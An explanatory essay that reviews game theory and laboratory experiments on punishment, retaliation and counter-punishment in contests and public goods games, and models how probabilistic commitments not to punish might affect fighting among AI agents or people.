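# Do optional commitments not to punish reduce retaliation among AI agents?

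## The game behind the question

In game theory, a commitment is a step a player takes in advance that removes a later choice or makes it less attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain from such a step, because someone who visibly cannot accept a low offer may get a higher one. Schelling's bargainer uses the commitment to make a threat firmer, whereas a player who commits not to punish gives up a threat.

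Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed laboratory and field evidence and concluded that punishment often provokes retaliation rather than cooperation. If the parties could commit in advance not to punish, the cycle of retaliation might stop early. The same might be true of AI agents, meaning programs that choose their own actions, including large language models placed in a game or a computer environment. No known experiment has tested this with AI agents. The existing work consists of theory, many experiments with people, and some measurements of AI agents in similar games, and comparing them requires a single fixed game.

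Punishment here means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. Raihani and Bshary use nearly the same definition, and they contrast it with an older one from biology, under which the target must first have cheated and must afterwards behave better. The broader definition suits a contest because a fair winner has not cheated and the loser may never meet them again. Retaliation is punishment in response to a loss, an attack or an earlier punishment, and counter-punishment is retaliation by someone who has just been punished. A promise is a statement about one's own future conduct that nothing enforces. It is a form of what economists call cheap talk, messages that bind nobody and don't reduce the sender's payoff. A promise not to punish leaves the option to punish unchanged, whereas a commitment removes it or makes the punisher give up more to use it.

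### Four stages

The game has two players and runs as follows.

1. Each player may take up a commitment not to punish, or decline it.
2. Both players learn who has taken it up.
3. They compete for a prize.
4. The loser may pay to hurt the winner, unless a commitment stands in the way.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard formal counterpart to Stage 1, a model by Renou in which each player first announces a subset of their possible actions and must then choose from it. A commitment not to punish is the subset that leaves out "punish". Committing is voluntary, and a player who declines keeps every option.

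Stage 2 matters a great deal because a commitment can influence the opponent only if they know about it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) illustrates this with an experiment in which one player proposes how to split 12 euros and the other sets the smallest share they will accept. If they do not agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. For selfish players, theory predicts that the proposer gets all 12 euros if they cannot see the responder's minimum, but that the responder gets 10 if the proposer sees a binding minimum first. Real responders asked for about half. Likewise, a commitment not to punish that the opponent never hears about can stop a punishment in stage 4 but cannot change how the opponent fights in stage 3.

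In this game, each commitment binds only the player who makes it, whatever the other player does. Zhu and colleagues use a different rule in their game for agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents propose actions, each then accepts or refuses the joint plan, and a single refusal frees everyone. They note that in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation, but a conditional one can. One-sided commitments help in games where ruling out a threat encourages the other side to cooperate. It is not obvious whether a contest is such a game, because a player who gives up retaliation may seem both less dangerous and safer to attack.

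### The contest

Stage 3 is a lottery contest, a model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced. Each player buys tickets for a prize, and the chance of winning equals one's share of all the tickets. Neither player gets the money for the tickets back. If one player spends x, the other spends y and the prize is worth V, the first player's expected payoff is

V × x / (x + y) − x.

Spending one more point raises the chance of winning by about y / (x + y)², so a selfish player keeps spending until V × y / (x + y)² falls to 1. If the two players are identical, x equals y, so the condition becomes V / 4x = 1 and each spends a quarter of the prize. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007) used a prize of 1,000 points in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, which gives 250 points each. Together the players spend half the value of the prize, and each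 has an expected net gain of 250 points. This benchmark is a poor forecast of behavior, because people spent more in most of the contest experiments the paper surveys.

In many contest experiments, the players cannot avoid the fight. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, added a peaceful option: no contest takes place if both players spend nothing. The four-stage game borrows this rule, with the prize split evenly when nobody spends. Without it, the number of contests could never change, so it would be impossible to tell whether a commitment leads to more of them.

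The study by Lacomba and colleagues also uses the existing game most similar to this one as a whole. Players divide an endowment between fighting and producing, a lottery picks the winner, and the winner decides how much of the loser's product to take. In two versions, the loser may destroy some or all of that product. The loser sees how much the winner wants before deciding in Resistance, but must decide before knowing in Scorched Earth. The game has no earlier stage at which players could renounce the destruction.

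### Why selfish players never punish

If players care only about their own points, meet only once, and know this about each other, we can work out what they will do by backward induction, which means solving the game from its last stage to its first.

By stage 4 the contest is over and the loser is down 250 points. If each point spent on punishment takes three points from the winner, the ratio that Abbink and colleagues used, a loser who spends z points ends at −250 − z, regardless of what the winner loses. The best choice is therefore z = 0. In stage 3 both players foresee this, so each spends 250 points on the contest, exactly as they would if punishment did not exist. Learning about the opponent's commitment in stage 2 does not affect this choice, because neither player was going to punish anyway. In stage 1 it therefore makes no difference whether a player commits, or whether the commitment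 works always, half the time or never. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change the result, because the same argument applies to the last round, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first.

The argument only works if punishers give something up by punishing. In the games of Lacomba and colleagues, a selfish winner takes everything the loser has left, so a selfish loser is indifferent between burning it and leaving it. Scorched Earth therefore has several equilibria, including one with complete destruction and no fighting. A small chance that the winner leaves something behind is enough to rule out these additional equilibria, because a selfish loser then does better by not destroying anything. In both versions, the benchmark is that each player spends half the endowment on the fight, the same as when losers cannot destroy anything.

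Nash equilibrium, a looser solution concept, requires only that neither player can gain by changing plans while the other's plan stays the same, so it can include threats that a player would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection, the refinement behind backward induction, rules out such threats. Bayer (2019), in *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games*, examined whether people draw this distinction when they judge a threat of punishment. Bayer found that punishment was credible because of motives such as negative reciprocity (the wish to answer harm with harm), and that subgame perfection did not make it more credible.

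So the question about commitments arises only if players punish for some reason that the selfish one-shot calculation leaves out. Anger is one possible reason. *Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models anger as frustration, which makes a player who gets less than they expected willing to give up money to hurt somebody. In this model, a loser who was confident of winning is more willing to punish than one who expected to lose.

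Players motivated by fairness or spite punish because of the gap between their scores. After the contest above, the winner is up 750 points and the loser is down 250. Each point the loser spends on punishment narrows that 1,000-point gap by two. To close it completely, the loser would have to spend 500 points, and both players would finish at −750. Raihani and Bshary argue that much punishment is competitive in this way, and that people punish more to draw level or get ahead than to reform anyone.

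A player may also retaliate from evolved or learned habit, without calculating at the time. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* presents an evolutionary model in which retaliation emerges without being built in. If the players will meet again and don't know which round is the last, even a selfish player can have a reason to hurt the winner now, because doing so may lead to restraint in later rounds.

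Contests seem to bring out such motives. Abbink and colleagues let members of competing teams punish their own team-mates after seeing what each had contributed. Selfish players would have ignored the option, but material losses towards the end of the experiment reached 869% of the equilibrium level, against 257% for teams without punishment. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that players never pay to punish. The result offers little evidence about revenge after defeat, however, because players were punishing team-mates, not opponents.

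### What "probabilistic" can mean

The strength of the commitment matters once players do punish. The binding probability, p, is the chance that the commitment removes the option to punish. "A probabilistic commitment" can describe three different arrangements.

In one of them, the player chooses p, the probability that the option to punish will vanish, and the opponent learns p before the contest. A player might choose 0.7 or 0.1, and the opponent can infer something from that choice. An experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, comes fairly close. Responders in a bargaining game chose both the smallest offer they would accept and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Many set the penalty too low to stop themselves from backing down, although proposers conceded more when the commitment was credible. However, responders were choosing a cost that determined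 whether backing down was worthwhile, not a probability.

In another arrangement, the player decides only whether to use the device, which fails at known odds. The closest experiment is in Sousa (2010), *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each member can pay into a common pot that benefits all four. After each round, they could pay to punish one another. In one treatment, every punishment took effect. In the other two, a random draw determined whether the group's punishments took effect, with a chance of 80% in one and 20% in the other. If a blocked punishment is treated as a commitment that binds, the three treatments correspond to binding probabilities of p = 0, p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. The threat of punishment still supported contributions when punishments took effect 80% of the time, but not at 20%. Participants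 could neither choose nor decline these odds, so the experiment is relevant to the effect of the device but not to the choice to use it.

Sousa also found that players punished low contributors more heavily when punishment seldom took effect. They paid only if it did, so heavy punishment had a low expected cost. This matters for any device with known odds. Suppose the device blocks punishment with probability p = 0.8, and losers respond by doubling the punishment they attempt. The amount that gets through is then 40% of the original, rather than the 20% expected if attempts stayed the same. An experimenter can detect this response only by drawing the ball after the loser has decided. If the loser learns beforehand that the option is gone, the data won't show whether they wanted to punish.

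The remaining arrangement is a quota, in which the player binds itself to let a fixed share of offences pass, say seven losses out of ten. This can behave quite differently from a separate draw at p = 0.7 after each loss. If a player loses ten contests but is angry enough to punish after only three, the quota blocks none of those punishments, because the player can meet it with the other seven losses. The draw would block about two of the three on average. The quota matches the draw only if chance, and not the player, picks which offences go unpunished. It also makes sense only over a series of contests, whereas the other two arrangements can apply to a single meeting.

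### Three outcomes that can part ways

"Less retaliation" is also ambiguous. It can mean that losers punish less often after a given contest, or that there is less punishment in total, which also depends on the number of contests. Neither quantity measures the players' payoffs.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A hundred pairs of players each face a prize of 1,000 points. If a pair fights, each player spends 250 points. If it stays peaceful, the two split the prize evenly. A loser who punishes spends 200 points to take 600 from the winner. Attacking a peaceful opponent gains a player almost 500 points over the even split, so the prospect of losing 600 can deter anyone who thinks retaliation is nearly certain. Now suppose that commitments cut the share of losers who punish from a half to a quarter, and that the number of contests may or may not change as a result.

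| Situation | Contests | Losers who punish | Punishments in total | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 40 | 50% | 20 | 320 |
| Commitments, same number of contests | 40 | 25% | 10 | 360 |
| Commitments, some more contests | 60 | 25% | 15 | 290 |
| Commitments, every pair fights | 100 | 25% | 25 | 150 |

Retaliation per contest halves in every row with commitments. If deterrence was doing nothing, total retaliation halves too and the players are richer. If twenty more pairs start fighting, total retaliation still falls, from 20 punishments to 15, but the average player loses 30 points because the extra contests burn more than the missing punishments save. If every pair fights, there is more retaliation in total than before and earnings fall by more than half. (The example holds spending in each contest at 250 points, although expected retaliation would change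 that as well.)

Experiments with people also show such divergence. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, let punished players strike back. Fear of this made people less willing to punish, which might look like progress if only first punishments were counted. But cooperation declined over time, and players wasted money on confrontations that left them with a relative loss. In the contests of Lacomba and colleagues, the divergence goes the other way. Among players who met a new opponent each round, the losers' power to destroy could reduce fighting and raise overall efficiency. A commitment that took this power away would, by construction, reduce destruction after each contest, but it might bring back some of the fighting that the fear of destruction had prevented.

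## Why losers retaliate after a contest

A commitment not to punish can prevent only retaliation that would otherwise have happened, so its value depends on how often and why losers retaliate when they are free to. The closest measurement comes from the contests of Lacomba and colleagues, in which each participant played one of three games. In Resistance (66 participants), losers see the winner's demand before deciding how much to destroy. In Scorched Earth (64), they must decide before seeing it. In Total Conquest (76), the winner can take any share of the loser's product and the loser cannot respond.

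Each participant played ten rounds against a new random opponent each time (strangers matching) and ten against the same opponent throughout (partners matching). Half began with strangers and half with partners. In the table of averages below, earnings and spending on the fight are fractions of the endowment. The destruction rate is the fraction of the remaining product that the loser destroys, and the take rate is the fraction of the undestroyed product that the winner claims.

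| | Total Conquest | Scorched Earth | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers: spending on the fight | 0.631 | 0.573 | 0.456 |
| Strangers: take rate | 0.981 | 0.929 | 0.645 |
| Strangers: destruction rate | none possible | 0.351 | 0.249 |
| Strangers: earnings | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.467 |
| Partners: spending on the fight | 0.381 | 0.371 | 0.278 |
| Partners: take rate | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.573 |
| Partners: destruction rate | none possible | 0.407 | 0.283 |
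| Partners: earnings | 0.619 | 0.542 | 0.645 |

### Destruction and deterrence among strangers

Most losses led to little or no retaliation, but when losers did retaliate, they usually destroyed everything. Among strangers, losers burned everything 29.8% of the time in Scorched Earth and 20.4% in Resistance, and these cases make up more than four-fifths of the average destruction rates.

The power to destroy made fighting less attractive. Players in Resistance spent 28% less on the contest than players in Total Conquest and earned 27% more. In Scorched Earth, spending was only 9% lower than in Total Conquest, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073), and earnings were no higher because losses from destruction offset what players saved on fighting.

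Resistance did better because it gave winners a reason to take less. The destruction rate rose almost one for one with the take rate, so a winner who took a large share could expect to lose much of the prize. Given how losers behaved, a winner who cared only about money would have done best by taking 62%, and the average winner took 64.5%. In Scorched Earth the loser moved first, and winners took 93% of what was left.

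If a commitment not to destroy bound every player in Resistance with certainty, the game would become Total Conquest. Judging by the averages, players would then spend 38% more on the fight and earn 21% less. The same change to Scorched Earth would leave earnings roughly unchanged. However, no player in these games chose to give up the power to destroy, so the comparison does not show what happens when only some players do.

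It also probably overstates what a commitment would give up in the four-stage game. Part of the benefit in Resistance came from winners taking less, but the prize in the four-stage game has a fixed value, so winners can't take less of it. The threat of retaliation can then work only by discouraging the fight itself. On that reasoning, Scorched Earth is the better guide to how much deterrence would be lost, and it suggests the loss would be modest.

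Losers also gave up little by destroying product, especially when the winner took a large share. A loser who burns 100 points of product loses only what the winner would have left, which is about 7 points at the average take in Scorched Earth, while the winner loses about 93. In the four-stage game, the winner loses three points for every point the loser gives up, which corresponds to a take of 75%. Losers there give up more for the same damage than they usually did in Scorched Earth, so a destruction rate of 35% may overestimate how often people would retaliate in the four-stage game.

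### How partners reached peace

Playing the same opponent repeatedly reduced fighting in all three games, mainly because some pairs stopped fighting altogether. Lacomba and colleagues classed a pair as peaceful if at least five of its ten rounds had no contest. In Total Conquest 13 of 38 pairs were peaceful, compared with 10 of 32 in Scorched Earth and 14 of 33 in Resistance. These differences could easily be due to chance. Peaceful pairs kept around 90% of their endowments on average. The others fought almost as hard as strangers and kept between 39% and 48%.

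Ten of these 37 peaceful pairs were at peace from the first round. In the other 27, peace followed a round in which one player spent nothing on the fight while the other spent something. The player who spent nothing was certain to lose that contest and left their whole endowment open to the winner. After such rounds, peace followed in the next round only 24% of the time in Total Conquest, 25% in Scorched Earth and 34% in Resistance.

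In Total Conquest, peace followed 44% of the time if the winner replied by taking relatively little, and 6% if the winner took a lot. In Scorched Earth the figures were 44% and 19%. In Resistance, taking little made no difference. Lacomba and colleagues point out that it was profitable there because it avoided destruction, so it was not a clear sign of good will.

Destruction did not help partners reach peace. In Scorched Earth, when players spent nothing and lost, peace followed 27% of the time if they then destroyed a large part of their product and 24% of the time if they destroyed little or none. In Resistance, the rates were 33% and 35%. With 36 observations in one game and 41 in the other, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected. As far as these data show, partners who renounced destruction would not have lost a way to reach peace. They would still have lost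 some protection, since winners took 57% from partners who could respond in Resistance and 81% from partners who could not in Total Conquest.

In the study by Lacomba and colleagues, peace came after one player unilaterally gave up fighting, rather than retaliation, and accepted an almost certain loss in view of the opponent. A player who commits not to retaliate gives up less, because they can still fight as hard as ever for the prize, so the commitment may persuade the opponent less. The study didn't offer players such a commitment, so its results don't show how opponents would interpret one.

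### When the punished strike back

In Resistance, as in the four-stage game, the loser moves last, so the winner cannot hit back. Experimenters have studied counter-punishment mostly in public goods games, where the first punishment is usually a response to a low contribution rather than a defeat.

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) found that cooperators were less willing to punish free riders, who contribute little or nothing, when counter-punishment was possible. In the earlier working paper, Nikiforakis reported that cooperation declined among both partners and strangers. Strangers face different opponents each round, so fear of a long feud with the same person cannot be the whole explanation.

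Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, asked whether the benefits of punishment outweigh its costs if the players have enough time. They placed 120 students in groups of four for thirty rounds, with ten groups in each of three treatments. One treatment had no punishment. Another allowed one anonymous opportunity to punish per round and gave members new identity numbers each round, so nobody could retaliate against a particular person. In the third, open-ended treatment, members kept their numbers, everyone saw who had punished whom, and new punishment stages followed as long as somebody punished and somebody could still afford to. Each point of punishment cost the punisher one unit of money and the target three.

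Both forms of punishment raised contributions from about 5 units out of 20 to about 13. In the second half of the experiment, members earned 22.67 units per round without punishment and 27.69 with the single anonymous opportunity to punish. In the open-ended treatment they earned 24.34, which was not reliably more than without punishment.

The cost of punishing explains much of the difference. When members had a single opportunity to punish, punishment fell by about 70% between the first half and the second, as contributions held up and members had less to punish. In the open-ended treatment, it fell by only about 25%. Members assigned about two-fifths of the punishment points in that treatment after the first punishment stage, when they often retaliate. Most of the heavy spending on punishment came from feuds in two of the ten groups, so the average describes few groups well. The difference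 in total punishment between the two treatments is not statistically significant.

Feuds were much more common in *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012). The experiment put 96 students in groups of four and 42 in pairs. Each student first chose whether to put 1 euro into a common pot, and five rounds of punishment followed. Groups went through this sequence three times and pairs five times, always with new people. Among the group members who punished, 80% also retaliated in the first sequence, 58% in the second and 42% in the third. They spent more on retaliation when they had received larger fines.

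Fehl and colleagues counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the target struck back, and the first player punished again. They found 71 vendettas in the groups, about one per group in each sequence, but only 12 in the pairs, or roughly one for every nine pairs. Vendettas in the groups lasted almost four of the five possible rounds, and 46% of them stopped only because the rounds ran out. Group members who took part in a vendetta earned €10.44 on average, against €17.05 for those who never did. Players in a vendetta lose money both by punishing and by being punished, but this may not explain the whole gap, since the two sets of people may have differed in other ways.

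The pairs in this experiment had little to fight about, since their members contributed about 80% of the time and both gained when both contributed. A contest with a single prize always produces a loser, so it might provoke more retaliation than the pairs showed, even though a two-player contest resembles the pairs more than the groups.

What provoked a vendetta may be more informative than group size. When a contributor punished someone who had contributed nothing, a vendetta followed in 23% of cases. When the target had contributed, or neither had, one followed in about half of cases. A loser who hurts a winner is usually punishing someone who broke no rule, so winners who could strike back might do so at closer to the higher rate. However, no one in this study had competed for a prize.

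Evidence is mixed on whether people retaliate less when the first punishment had an obvious justification. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), 336 students played fifteen rounds, either as individuals or in teams of three that made each decision together. In half the treatments, anyone who received a punishment could strike back once. Those who had punished a below-average contributor, and so had an obvious justification, lost an average of 1.87 points to counter-punishment. Those who had punished somebody else lost 2.63, but the difference was not significant.

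The experiments also differed in whether cooperation survived. In Fehl and colleagues' experiment, the share of contributors rose from 48% to 72% over the three sequences despite the vendettas, whereas cooperation collapsed in Nikiforakis's. In both, players who kept retaliating against each other suffered heavy losses.

### Anger or calculation

Lacomba and colleagues compared losers who had seen a high take with losers who could only expect one. If losers destroy because they have a settled view of what is fair, they should destroy as much before a take as after it, provided they can foresee it. In Resistance, the highest fifth of take rates averaged 87.5%, and losers who saw such a take destroyed 56.7% of their product. In Scorched Earth, losers destroyed only 35.1% before winners took an average of 92.9%. The difference in destruction is significant (p = 0.024). Losers destroyed more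 in Resistance even though burning 100 points cost them about 12 points at those high takes, compared with about 7 in Scorched Earth.

This is hard to explain with a theory in which people simply dislike unequal payoffs. Lacomba and colleagues used the best-known model of that kind, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, to calculate that strangers should spend 0.438 of their endowments on the fight in both games. Strangers spent 0.456 in Resistance, close to the prediction, but 0.573 in Scorched Earth. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that punishment comes mainly from immediate emotions such as anger, and less from feelings about something that has not happened yet.

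The result could have other explanations. Losers in Scorched Earth may have hoped for a merciful winner, in which case they did not expect the take. In Resistance, a winner who claimed 87.5% was asking for far more than usual despite a threat, which may have seemed more insulting than the same demand in a game where nearly everyone made it. The result is good evidence that people react more strongly to an act they have witnessed, but weaker evidence that they feel anger.

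The rise in spending over time also suggests that emotion plays a part. Among strangers in Total Conquest, average spending rose from 0.520 of the endowment in the first round to 0.715 in the tenth, and it also rose in the other two games. After a contest, losers in Total Conquest and Scorched Earth increased their spending more than winners did, by 3.5 and 7.2 percentage points of the endowment respectively, after controlling for the odds they had faced. There was no such effect in Resistance. Losing a lottery with known odds gives a player no information about the next opponent, so a player who was only updating beliefs would have no reason to increase spending more after a loss than after a win.

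In another treatment with 40 participants, the rules forced winners to take everything. Spending was also high, but it did not grow from round to round, so the escalation may depend on the loser seeing another person choose to take. Losers almost always faced a new opponent next, so any anger behind the escalation would usually have been directed at someone who had done nothing to them.

Losing a contest does not seem to make people mean towards everybody. In *The effect of contest participation and contest outcome on subsequent prosocial behavior*, Moyal and Ritov (2020) had online participants answer questions, some of them in competition with an opponent, and told the competitors at random that they had won or lost. Everyone then imagined dividing $10 with an uninvolved person. Winners offered the least, $2.37, while losers offered $2.97 and people who had not competed offered $3.36. The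 gap between losers and non-competitors could be chance. However, nobody in this experiment had seen a winner take their property, and the losers could not act against the person who beat them.

Kamei and Tabero studied motives more directly, using what teams wrote in a one-minute chat before each decision. Two coders marked the reasons that came up. Teams that gave an emotional reason for striking back assigned about 0.8 more points of counter-punishment, and no other motive in the analysis had a significant effect. Kamei and Tabero called counter-punishment "exclusively" emotional in an August 2025 draft but removed that word in the September version.

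The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The analysis of counter-punishment covers only 69 decisions and did not test emotion against deterrence. The coders agreed no better than chance on when a team was striking back to prevent future punishment, so Kamei and Tabero left that motive out. Deterrence also had little chance to matter in the game, because the teams' identity letters changed every round and no team could earn a reputation for hitting back. The chats show that anger is one reason for counter-punishment, but we can't tell from them how much calculation was also involved.

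Some people do calculate before they retaliate. In an experiment by Fehl and colleagues, punishment jumped in the last of the five rounds once participants had been through the sequence before and could guess when it would end. About ten of the 96 participants accounted for the jump, each spending close to 90 cents. Many of them were retaliating for punishments from several rounds earlier and had waited until their targets could no longer respond. Cooperators in Nikiforakis's experiments also calculated, punishing less when they could be punished in return. The evidence suggests that anger often makes people want to retaliate, but that they still consider the cost, the timing and the risk of being punished back.

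### What the motives mean for a commitment made in advance

In the four-stage game, players decide whether to commit before the contest, when nobody has yet lost anything. If retaliation comes from anger, a player's wishes change after losing. Giving up the option to punish may seem easy beforehand because the player does not yet want to use it. The commitment then has to hold when the player most regrets it. It would prevent punishments that the player would otherwise carry out, and since angry losers tend to punish as much as they can, preventing each one could avoid substantial losses.

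Losers stay angry even when they cannot retaliate. In Total Conquest, losers had no way to retaliate and instead spent more in their next contest. Counting only punishments would miss this increase, so an experiment might appear successful while the fighting got worse. Binding every loser might also make winners bolder, because losers could no longer act on the anger that made their threat of retaliation believable.

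If players retaliate to close an unfair gap, what they want need not change between the first stage and the last. A player who knows they will want to close the gap has little reason to commit not to, unless they expect the opponent to fight less hard in return. The same is true of a player who uses the threat of retaliation to discourage attacks. Both kinds of player would tend to decline the commitment, so it would mostly attract players who were unlikely to punish anyway. Those who committed could then retaliate less after a contest than those who declined, even if the commitment itself had prevented very little retaliation.

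Some participants in the study by Fehl and colleagues were willing to wait for revenge. A commitment that covers only the minutes after a contest would not stop such players, so it would also have to cover later opportunities to punish the same opponent.

The effect of a commitment also depends on which punishments it covers. One that ruled out only counter-punishment could increase the retaliation it was supposed to reduce. If winners committed not to strike back while losers remained free to punish, losers would no longer fear counter-punishment, and more of them might punish. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, free riders received significantly less punishment in the first stage when members could retaliate than when they could not. That fear does harm in a public goods game because it protects people who contribute nothing, but after a fair contest it protects a winner who has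 done nothing wrong.

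## What a given chance of being bound does to the contest

If a commitment binds only some of the time, losers keep part of their power to retaliate, and opponents can take that into account before they fight. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the binding probability p can affect the contest, but it does not predict how often anyone will retaliate.

### When the players have to fight

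Suppose both players have taken up the commitment and both know p. They fight the lottery contest for a prize V, and a random draw then determines whether the loser is bound. A free loser retaliates with probability r, which takes h from the winner and costs the loser k. Before the draw, the winner can expect to lose H to retaliation and the loser can expect to spend C on it:

H = (1 − p) × r × h

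C = (1 − p) × r × k

Winning is then worth V − H and losing is worth −C. The difference, V − H + C, is what a player gains by winning instead of losing, so it takes the place of V in the ordinary contest. Two identical players each spend a quarter of it:

spending = (V − H + C) / 4

Each wins half the time, so each expects (V − H) / 2 − C / 2, minus that spending. This simplifies to

expected payoff = (V − H − 3C) / 4

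Now suppose the prize is 100 points and half of the losers who are free to retaliate do so, each losing 10 points to take 30 from the winner.

| Binding probability | Spending per player | Contests that end in retaliation | Average loss to retaliation, both players | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 50% | 20 | 17.5 |
| 0.4 | 23.5 | 30% | 12 | 20.5 |
| 0.8 | 24.5 | 10% | 4 | 23.5 |
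| 1 | 25 | 0% | 0 | 25 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 makes winning more attractive, so the two players together spend 4 more points on the fight. But they lose 16 fewer points to retaliation, so together they end up 12 points better off. The increase in spending is consistent with the contests of Lacomba and colleagues, where strangers fought hardest when losers could destroy nothing.

A higher p always helps two identical players who cannot avoid the contest, whatever the numbers, because H and C both reduce the payoff and both shrink as p rises. Fighting increases only if retaliation hurts the winner more than the loser (h greater than k).

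### When a player can choose whether to attack

Now suppose that one player can either leave the other alone or attack, and that a successful attack brings a gain of G before any retaliation. The attacker expects to lose (1 − p) × r × h afterwards. A player who cares only about money, and who stays peaceful when the two options are equally good, will not attack as long as

p ≤ 1 − G / (r × h).

With the numbers above, r × h is 15. If G is 6, the limit is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. At p = 0.6, the attacker would gain 6 and expect to lose 6, so it does not attack and there is no retaliation. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 3, so it attacks. Retaliation then follows 10% of the time, which means the stronger commitment produces more retaliation than the weaker one.

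The worst binding probability is just above the limit, where every attack is worthwhile for the attacker and retaliation follows almost 20% of the time. Beyond that point retaliation declines again, reaching zero at p = 1, but the attacks continue. If the attacker's gain is taken from the victim, at p = 0.8 the attacker gains 3 points on average and the victim loses 7. At p = 1 the victim loses 6.

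Real attackers would differ in G, which smooths out the jump. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 15, the share of players who attack equals p, and the share of encounters that end in retaliation is 0.5 × p × (1 − p). This share is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 12.5%. An experimenter who compared only p = 0 with p = 1 would see no retaliation in either condition and might conclude that the commitment did not affect retaliation.

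Deterrence can work only if the expected loss from retaliation exceeds the gain from attacking. In the four-stage game with a prize of 100, a player who attacks an opponent who has spent nothing gains almost 50 points over the even split. An expected loss of 15 points is too small to deter that attack at any p. Even if every loser who was free to retaliate did so and took 60 points, the limit on p would be only about 0.17. For prizes of this size, the threat is mostly too weak to prevent attacks, so weakening it further does little harm. The limit matters more when a small provocation would lead to a large response.

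### If the odds change how often losers retaliate

The model assumes that the players are identical, know all the odds, and care only about money until one of them has lost. Its most doubtful assumption is that free losers retaliate at the same rate, r, whatever the value of p.

A fixed r has some theoretical support. Sousa used Fehr and Schmidt's model to analyze a two-player public goods game in which one player is selfish and the other dislikes being behind. If each point spent on punishment takes three points from the selfish player, the other player punishes when being one point behind feels at least half as bad as losing a point. The chance that the punishment takes effect doesn't change this condition, because the punisher loses points only if the selfish player does too.

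In Sousa's experiment, however, the odds did seem to matter. After controlling for contributions, players assigned less punishment overall when it might not take effect. But the more punishment a player had escaped in earlier rounds, the more the others assigned to that player later. Sousa calls this accumulated anger, but players who had escaped a lot of punishment were often persistent free riders, and the others may simply have judged their whole record. Sousa also describes a one-shot experiment by Walker and Halloran, which found that uncertain enforcement made no significant difference to punishment or cooperation.

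The first result of the model holds even if r changes a lot. At p = 0.8, if every free loser retaliated, each player's expected payoff would fall from 23.5 to 22, still well above the 17.5 they get without commitments. In the attack game, angrier losers would strengthen deterrence. With r = 1, the limit rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the attacker no longer gains by attacking at p = 0.8, provided the attacker knows how angry the victim would be. If commitments instead made free losers more forgiving, so that only 30% retaliated, the limit would fall to about 0.33.

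### Punishment that takes effect only sometimes

Sousa's model has a deterrence limit of the same form. A selfish player contributes only if the probability that punishment takes effect exceeds the gain from free riding divided by the loss from being punished. The rules of the experiment give a rough estimate of that limit.

Each member of a group of four had 20 units per round. Contributors got back 0.4 of each unit they contributed, so a free rider gained 12 by keeping all 20. Punishment could at most take away the free rider's income for the round, which was 44 if the other three contributed everything. When punishments took effect 20% of the time, the expected loss was at most 8.8, so no amount of punishment could make free riding unprofitable within a round. When they took effect 80% of the time, a fine of about 15 was enough to cancel the gain, and the other three members could impose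 it with five of their combined thirty punishment points.

The results fit this calculation. The table gives averages per player and round for the 96 participants.

| Punishments that take effect | Equivalent p | Contribution out of 20 | Loss from punishing and being punished | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 13.20 | 5.98 | 22.75 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 12.67 | 3.11 | 24.54 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 6.82 | 1.63 | 22.46 |

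At p = 0.2, players kept nearly all the cooperation and lost about half as much to punishment. At p = 0.8, they lost even less to punishment, but cooperation fell by almost half. This fits the model if the limit lies between these values. However, average earnings did not differ significantly between the treatments. The data also cannot show where cooperation starts to fail, because no values between 0.2 and 0.8 were tested.

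The groups also stayed together for ten rounds, so members learned from what happened as well as from the announced odds. At 20%, most groups rarely saw a punishment take effect. Sousa suggests that people may need to see punishment to fear it, but the experiment cannot separate that explanation from the low expected loss. An effective threat is seldom carried out, so if Sousa is right, a partly binding commitment could weaken deterrence more than the calculation implies.

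### Attacking out of fear

The deterrence limit assumes that an attack is made for gain, but fear can also lead to attack. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) analyzed how a small initial chance of attack might grow because each side fears the other's fear. In a first-strike game by Abbink and de Haan, up to 80% of participants struck even though striking brought no material benefit.

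Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to that game and ran it with 228 students in pairs. In each of twelve rounds, players earned AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one weapon for AU$1. They could also pay AU$1.50 to strike, and had a last chance to do so in a thirteenth round. If the striker had more weapons, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones, and could never strike back. If the two had the same number, a strike ruined both. Striking earned nothing, so selfish players who expected each other to be selfish would neither buy weapons nor strike.

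When players could see each other's weapons, 17 of 29 pairs became unequally armed. In 13 of those, the player with more weapons struck, nine times as soon as they got ahead. Nobody struck while arsenals were equal. In terms of commitments, equal arsenals resemble p = 0 with certain retaliation, while unequal ones resemble p = 1 for the weaker player.

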